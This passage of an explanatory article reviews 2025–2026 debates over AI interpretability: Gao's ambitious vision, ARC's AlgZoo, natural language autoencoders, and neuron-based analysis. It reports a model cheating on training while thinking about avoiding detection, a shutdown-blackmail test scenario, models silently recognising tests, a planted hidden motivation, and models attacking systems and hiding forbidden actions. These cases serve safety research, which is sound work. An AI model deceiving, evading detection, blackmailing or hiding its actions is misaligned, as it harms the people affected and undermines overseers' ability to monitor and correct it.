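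The post's insistence on near-term usefulness drew criticism. One commenter asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world before inventing them. The team had partly anticipated this objection. It thinks some of the field should keep doing open-ended research, but that too many researchers already prefer it.

### The ambitious position

Leo Gao of OpenAI, lead author of the SAE study of GPT-4, replied within days in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, which gave his personal views. He thought reports of the death of ambitious interpretability were "greatly exaggerated".

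He first argues that real understanding can settle questions that behaviour leaves open, such as whether a model is scheming against its developers. He compares this to debugging a program. A programmer can print a few values and guess what went wrong, or use a debugger to look at the program's state directly, which often shows that several of the guesses were wrong.

Gao's second argument is that a safety method that works today for unknown reasons might stop working without warning, because he expects the most powerful AI systems to look very different from current models. Researchers who know why a method works have a better chance of predicting whether it will work on new systems, or at least of noticing when it is about to fail. He compares using a method without that knowledge to changing a program's settings until a bug disappears. The Sonnet 4.5 case doesn't refute this argument,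 because success on one model is limited evidence about a very different successor.

A commenter added that developers who use an interpretability tool to decide how to change a model may end up selecting for models whose problems the tool can't detect. A deeper understanding might be harder to evade this way, and might let developers correct the cause of a problem instead of training against a warning signal.

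Gao also disputes the claim that ambitious research has no good way to measure progress. Researchers could replace a feature's real activations with ones predicted from its explanation, or replace everything that a proposed circuit treats as irrelevant, and check whether the model still works as well. But he admits that the strongest such measures give "a score of precisely zero" for every existing technique, so researchers have to use weaker ones. He takes this to mean that the field has plenty of room to improve, though a pragmatist could reasonably take it as a sign that the goal is too far away.

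Gao's best evidence of progress is OpenAI's work on sparse circuits. In 2022, researchers explained one simple behaviour of a language model with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels in total. Their explanation did not cover the MLPs. OpenAI's newer circuits explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. To check a circuit, the researchers fix every other part of the model at its average value over the whole training text, and the model can still do the task. Gao writes that a person can often fully understand one of these circuits in a day.

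The comparison makes the newer method look better than it is, as Gao partly acknowledges, because OpenAI found these circuits in small models it had trained from scratch to have few internal connections and so be easier to read. Even in these models, random neurons are much harder to interpret than those in the chosen circuits. Gao doesn't expect the method itself to scale to frontier models. He hopes it could lead to an interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model, and that studying this would help researchers build an interpretable GPT-2.

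The most serious objection in the comments is that full human understanding may be impossible in principle, because models absorb more of the world's detail than any person could hold in mind. Understanding could instead mean being able to answer any particular question about the model, given enough time, but the commenter points out that a fully reliable answer would still require showing that nothing elsewhere in the model overturns it. If researchers settle for merely well-supported answers, it is not obvious how their goal differs from the pragmatic one.

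This objection works against a literal reading of "fully understand", a goal Gao says might be impossible. It is much weaker against his argument that researchers should try to understand far more than they do. The commenter also liked most of the ambitious research programmes and wanted them to continue.

### Unexplained models with fewer than 1,500 parameters

In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation, released *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny models that both sides could use to test their views. The models have between 8 and 1,408 parameters and are trained on simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. The largest model that ARC believed it "more-or-less" fully understood had 32 parameters. ARC had failed to fully understand the next largest model it had studied in depth, which had 432.

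ARC's standard for an explanation is unusually strict. Researchers must work out a model's accuracy from its weights, without running the model on examples and counting the mistakes. One test is whether the explanation estimates the accuracy at least as well as running examples would, for the same amount of computation.

The smallest case that ARC describes has 10 parameters and receives only two numbers, x₀ and x₁, so the second-largest is just the smaller one. The model's choice depends on whether this quantity is positive or negative:

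Δ = a₀x₀ − a₁x₁

If a₀ and a₁ were equal, Δ would be positive exactly when x₀ is larger, and the model would never be wrong. Their values depend on which of six regions the pair of numbers falls in. In four regions they differ in a way that can't cause a mistake. In the other two they differ by about 1 part in 2,048, so the model can go wrong only when the two numbers are almost equal. ARC used this to calculate an error rate of about 1 in 13,000 (1 in 2π × 2,048), which is very close to the measured rate. Estimating the rate that precisely from examples would have taken tens of thousands of them.

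ARC also asks whether an explanation leaves too much to coincidence. It measures, in bits, the total surprise of the facts the explanation relies on. A yes-or-no result with even odds counts as one bit. The 10-parameter explanation uses about 40 bits, mostly because a₀ and a₁ are nearly equal in two regions. ARC considers the model fully understood because training plausibly had to select the weights with about 40 bits of precision. Checking every region does not work for larger models, because the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps in the computation.

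The 432-parameter model finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy, using 16 neurons. ARC worked out roughly what five of them do. One tracks the largest number up to the step before last, for example, and others compare the latest number with the largest so far. ARC used the idea to build a model by hand that is 99% accurate. But most of the other 11 neurons have denser connections, and ARC could not match them to parts of the handmade model. It also could not use its partial account to estimate the real model's accuracy well.

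This is awkward for researchers who aim for complete understanding. Even GPT-2 XL has about 3.5 million times as many parameters as the model ARC failed to fully understand. ARC argues that researchers probably need to find models with a few hundred parameters "pretty easy" before they can hope to fully understand a large language model.

Still, AlgZoo does not show that complete understanding is impossible. ARC thinks the field has put too little effort into fully understanding slightly complex models, and its standard is much stricter than the one OpenAI used for its sparse circuits. ARC also trained these models without trying to make them readable. A pragmatist might add that the five neurons are a real discovery, and that whether the other 11 matter depends on what someone wants to know.

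Readers soon explained more of the 432-parameter model. One found that a simple formula closely fits the activity of four neurons. The formula uses the two largest numbers so far and the time since the largest appeared. These early analyses did not meet ARC's challenge, which was to estimate the model's accuracy from its weights as efficiently as one could by running it on examples.

In May 2026, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* reported success on networks with random weights. Its method estimates a network's average output by tracking statistics such as the average and spread of the activations from layer to layer, which takes less computation than running examples. But these networks had none of the learned structure that makes AlgZoo's models hard to explain.

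ARC ultimately wants an algorithm that can produce such estimates for large trained models. This might avoid the objection that no human could keep all the detail in mind, because no human would need to. It would also change what counts as success; ARC describes its approach as "ambitious" and "mechanistic", but perhaps not as "interpretability".

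## Neurons re-examined and activations translated into text, 2026

ARC hoped to hand the details to an algorithm, and Jacob Steinhardt, who co-founded the research lab Transluce, proposed a similar but less strict approach in December 2025. In *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, he argued that researchers should train AI systems to understand other AI systems for them. He thought the pragmatic camp gave too little weight to how networks build complex computations out of simpler ones, and that the ambitious camp's programme was very indirect and "potentially impossible".

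He proposes giving an AI assistant a task that it can do well only if it has learned something about the inside of the model under study, such as predicting the effect of switching off certain neurons. Developers train the assistant on a very large number of examples and design it so that people can extract what it has learned. In his group's system, Predictive Concept Decoders, one network compresses a model's activations into a short list of concepts, and a second network predicts the model's behaviour from that list alone. With further training, the second network can also answer a user's questions, still using only the list.

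Steinhardt expects such an assistant to approach a complete understanding of the model as the assistant's size and training data grow. Nobody has shown this, and an assistant might instead learn rough cues that predict behaviour well enough. Even if he is right, people would get only the assistant's answers, not its understanding. But researchers can check many of those answers by experiment, and they can improve the assistant by spending more on its training, which they can't do for a person reading attribution graphs.

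### How a natural language autoencoder works

In May 2026 Anthropic published a broadly similar system that produces ordinary prose. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) is the public account, and *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) is the technical one.

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) involves three copies of one language model. The first is the target, the model under study, whose weights stay fixed. The second, the activation verbalizer, receives a list of activations from the target and writes a text about it. The third, the activation reconstructor, receives only that text and tries to produce the original numbers:

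h → text → ĥ

Here h is the target's list of activations at one token and ĥ is the reconstructor's version of it. The activations come from the residual stream, the running list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to. Anthropic trains the verbalizer and the reconstructor together to bring ĥ as close to h as possible. The verbalizer tries out texts, and reinforcement learning makes the ones that score well more likely.

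Suppose the target has processed the first line of a couplet and is about to write the second. If the verbalizer writes "a rhyming poem", the reconstructor can produce activations typical of poems but will miss what is specific to this one. It can get closer if the verbalizer adds that the line will probably end in "rabbit". Anthropic's NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 produced explanations like this before the model had written the rhyme. A year earlier, Anthropic's researchers had needed an attribution graph to find the same kind of planning in Haiku.

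An SAE also passes activations through a bottleneck and reconstructs them, but its bottleneck is a list of numbered features, and someone has to work out what each one means. An NLA's bottleneck is English text, which makes it much easier to use but also makes its errors much easier to believe.

### What the translations found

Anthropic used NLAs in pre-release safety testing of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. Unlike most earlier work, this work was on some of the strongest models of their day. When Mythos Preview cheated on a training task, the NLA text described thoughts about avoiding detection. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, and NLAs helped researchers find the training data responsible.

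The team also looked for signs that a model had recognised a safety test without mentioning it. Good behaviour in a test the model has recognised is weaker evidence of how it would behave elsewhere. In one simulation, Claude learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and learns a compromising secret about him. In some runs Claude did not blackmail him and wrote nothing about a test, but the NLA text included "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

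In a test of whether Claude would do something destructive while coding, such as deleting important files, NLA texts showed signs 16% of the time that Claude recognized it was being tested, although it never wrote that it suspected anything. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of programming problems, and below 1% in real conversations with users who had agreed to let Anthropic train on their data. Anthropic's public account doesn't specify which version of Claude these figures describe.

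The low figure for real conversations shows that the verbalizer's mentions of tests depend on the activations it receives, but it doesn't show that the target had recognized the test. The verbalizer began as a copy of the same model, so it can recognize a contrived scenario. Given activations that encode an engineer, a shutdown and a secret, it might infer that the situation looks staged and attribute that thought to the target.

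This is the main objection to NLAs, and Anthropic raises a version of it. The texts sometimes contain inventions, such as a claim that a transcript included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket". A reader can catch these by checking the transcript, but claims about the model's reasoning can't be checked this way because there is no transcript of it. Training rewards text from which the reconstructor can rebuild the activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also acknowledge that it does not directly reward text for being faithful, or even readable, so in principle a private code between the two networks would work as well as a faithful description.

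The texts became more informative during training on all three models the team evaluated (Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6). For instance, they revealed a user's occupation when the conversation implied it. This is decent evidence that the activations contain the information, though not that the model used it to choose its answer. Anthropic's researchers read NLA texts for recurring themes rather than single claims, and try to confirm their findings with other methods.

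In one test, they returned to the planted-flaw exercise, using a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that they had trained to have a hidden motivation behind dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate into every recipe and asking for tips. An automated auditor tried to identify the motivation. Earlier tools had helped by leading auditors to the training data that planted the flaw, so this time the auditor had no access to that data. It identified the motivation 12% to 15% of the time with NLAs and less than 3% of the time without them, even when it had other interpretability tools.

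NLAs are also limited by how much compute they need. An NLA writes hundreds of tokens for each activation. At 300 tokens each, explaining every position in a 10,000-token transcript would take 3 million tokens. Anthropic's Jacobian lens (J-lens) needs less compute. It reads concepts out of a layer with a single fixed table, built by averaging how small changes at that layer affect the model's later computation. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that discards the noisiest parts of that average and more reliably shows the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning.

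### Cammarata's case for neurons

An NLA produces text for any activation, whether or not it has read the activation correctly, so its output can't be used to measure what share of a model anyone understands. The figure that drew attention in 2026 came from a return to single neurons, which most of the field had abandoned as units of study. In October Nick Cammarata, who had started OpenAI's 2023 neuron project and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* describes Goodfire as an Anthropic-backed startup that OpenAI considered buying, so the company has a commercial interest in the answer to how much of a model is understood.

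Cammarata says that about 1.7% of neurons were found to be interpretable in 2023. After preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model with about 32 billion parameters, he estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles have a single main job, though many of these also have minor offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%.

A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. In many recent language models, a neuron multiplies two numbers that it computes from its input:

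activation = SiLU(gate) × up

SiLU is a function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and squashes large negative ones to nearly zero, so the gate mostly determines whether the neuron fires. The other number, "up", can be positive or negative. With a gate of 4, an "up" of 2 gives an activation of about 8, and an "up" of −2 gives about −8. Different texts may produce the two signs, so it makes sense to count them separately, but doing so is also more lenient, because a neuron with one role when positive and an unrelated role when negative counts as two clean poles. If 90% of poles were clean and the two poles of a neuron were independent, about 81% of neurons would be clean on both sides.

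The rise from 1.7% to 90% reflects a different model, much better tools and a different measure, so it doesn't show three years of progress on one scale. The 2023 score measured how well GPT-4 could predict a neuron's activations, whereas the new estimate is based on whether a pole's activations belong together. Nobody has worked out how much each change contributed to the rise.

Cammarata explains the neurons that still look polysemantic by what he calls recursive generalization. As a neuron develops during training, it starts to detect things related to what it already detects, as a branch grows smaller branches. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think the network had packed two unrelated things into it. According to the superposition account, a network does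 this when it is short of neurons, and you can learn almost nothing about how it works from which things share a neuron. Cammarata thinks those things are connected by how the neuron developed.

Much of his evidence comes from InceptionV1, an early image-recognition model and the source of the field's best-known examples. He now thinks the neuron that responds to both cat faces and car fronts is detecting a V shape they share, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news report based partly on MIT Technology Review's interview with him. When he and a colleague first studied the model's last layer, they found almost no interpretable neurons. He has since retrained the model with ordinary architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and reports that 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer are easy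 to interpret.

He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes, which is a good test of the two accounts. If a shortage of neurons forces a network to overlap unrelated concepts, neurons in the small versions should mix them the most. Instead, he reports that their neurons covered broader concepts, with one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger version had several. This is a reason to doubt that the toy models that showed superposition were a good guide to real networks, or at least to this one, though it doesn't contradict them, since they learned from artificial data.

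Cammarata says the 90% figure depends on what counts as one thing and on how weak an activation the auditor considers. For example, a neuron that fires strongly on the Titanic fires weakly on other voyages and on steam engines. In relatively small samples that he examined more closely, counting only strong activations, he says about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures. He included an overall number because early reviewers felt lost without one, and he asks readers to treat it as a rough guide.

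### Goodfire's measurements and the replies

The companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), came out on 10 November. It examines Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to only a few groups of neurons, called experts. When the researchers set the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero on each pass through the model, its loss rose by 2.9%. They conclude that a neuron affects the model's output mainly when it fires strongly, which would make it acceptable for a label to fit only strong activations.

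Tigges and colleagues then had AI agents experiment on neurons and write descriptions of them. Given a description, a second model could distinguish passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. Comparison with random text is a lenient test, as it was for OpenAI's 2023 score. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and substituted activations simulated from its description, which repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired this way. If switching the neuron off did 10 units of damage, of which at most 8 were repairable, the simulation would repair about 5.8. The agents could also write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. The researchers still describe some neurons as "genuinely polysemantic".

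Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, reached a similar view in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by studying what neurons do to the output. A neuron adds its activation times a fixed list of numbers to the residual stream, and they used the J-lens to interpret those lists. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires on text about a password-cracking program and on text about the fourth Gospel. It adds "John" in both cases, for John the Ripper and for the Gospel's author, though it looks polysemantic from the inputs alone. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

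Their second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), reports more mixed results. The chosen neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, much as SAE features had done worse than a linear probe in DeepMind's work. But the neurons beat keyword search and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in modified models.

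In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models had to keep for each token to limit the rise in loss to Goodfire's 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 because the largest model has 36 times as many neurons. Someone using the neuron approach on that model would need more than three days to read the labels for a single token, at one label a second.

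The same post points out that Goodfire left one always-active expert untouched. With that expert included, Goodfire's rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%, although ranking all the neurons together would lower the share needed to 12%. These figures correct the claim about sparsity but don't test whether 90% of poles have one main job, which inneratom-ai plans to study next.

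In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) objects instead to the choice of texts, and wants the method tried on gibberish, jailbreaks and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself. This seems fair, since safety researchers mostly care about unusual situations. testingthewaters also suggests checking whether an explanation predicts behaviour better than reading the prompt does, and notes that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether results on open models carry over to those companies' models. Cammarata says he found similar results in models of up to trillions of parameters, including the open model Kimi K3, but his percentages are for Qwen3-32B.

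Others thought the essay was too optimistic. In the news report on the essay, Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a "hunch". Jacob Hilton of ARC estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's inner workings, and objected that the essay gave the public an unrealistic idea of the field.

### From labels to an explanation

Cammarata's 90% and Hilton's 0.01% can both be roughly right, because a network's behaviour depends on how its neurons combine as well as on what each one responds to. Imagine two networks that each have a neuron for harmful requests and a neuron for fiction, and that refuse when a score is above zero:

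network A: score = 2 × harmful − 1 × fiction

network B: score = 2 × harmful − 3 × fiction

The neurons have the same labels in both networks. If someone asks for something harmful as part of a story, both neurons have an activation of 1. Network A then scores 1 and refuses, while network B scores −1 and complies. A real model uses hundreds of thousands of neurons across many layers to process each token, and small errors in their descriptions may add up.

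Researchers can also trace the connections between neurons. Tigges and colleagues group a neuron's activity by which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use it. inneratom-ai credits Transluce with showing in November 2025 that circuits built from neurons can be small and faithful to the model. Steinhardt's answer to this complexity was still to train an assistant, because he thought explanations would have to capture how the parts combine.

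Neurons are also only part of the network, since they sit in the MLPs and attention has none. Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, says in the Cognitive Revolution podcast interview *Thinking in Silico* that MLPs are already fairly tractable, but he expects attention and the residual stream to need different tools. Anthropic's attribution graphs had also failed most badly on attention.

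### Anthropic changes its priorities

On 3 December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from the goal behind those graphs. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gives the team's main historical aim as "fully understanding the mechanisms of neural network models" by splitting them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. Over the previous year the team had shifted towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards studying models at other levels of abstraction.

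Lindsey writes that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proven difficult, but he focuses mostly on new demands on the team. Claude and other AI models had attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators wanted to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Reading a model's written reasoning was also becoming a weaker safeguard. Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

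Translating activations into text has proved easier than explaining mechanisms, and Anthropic now bases some monitors of its deployed models on such tools. Amodei had set 2027 as the target for reliably detecting most problems in a model. In early December 2026, Lindsey wrote that these monitors were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.
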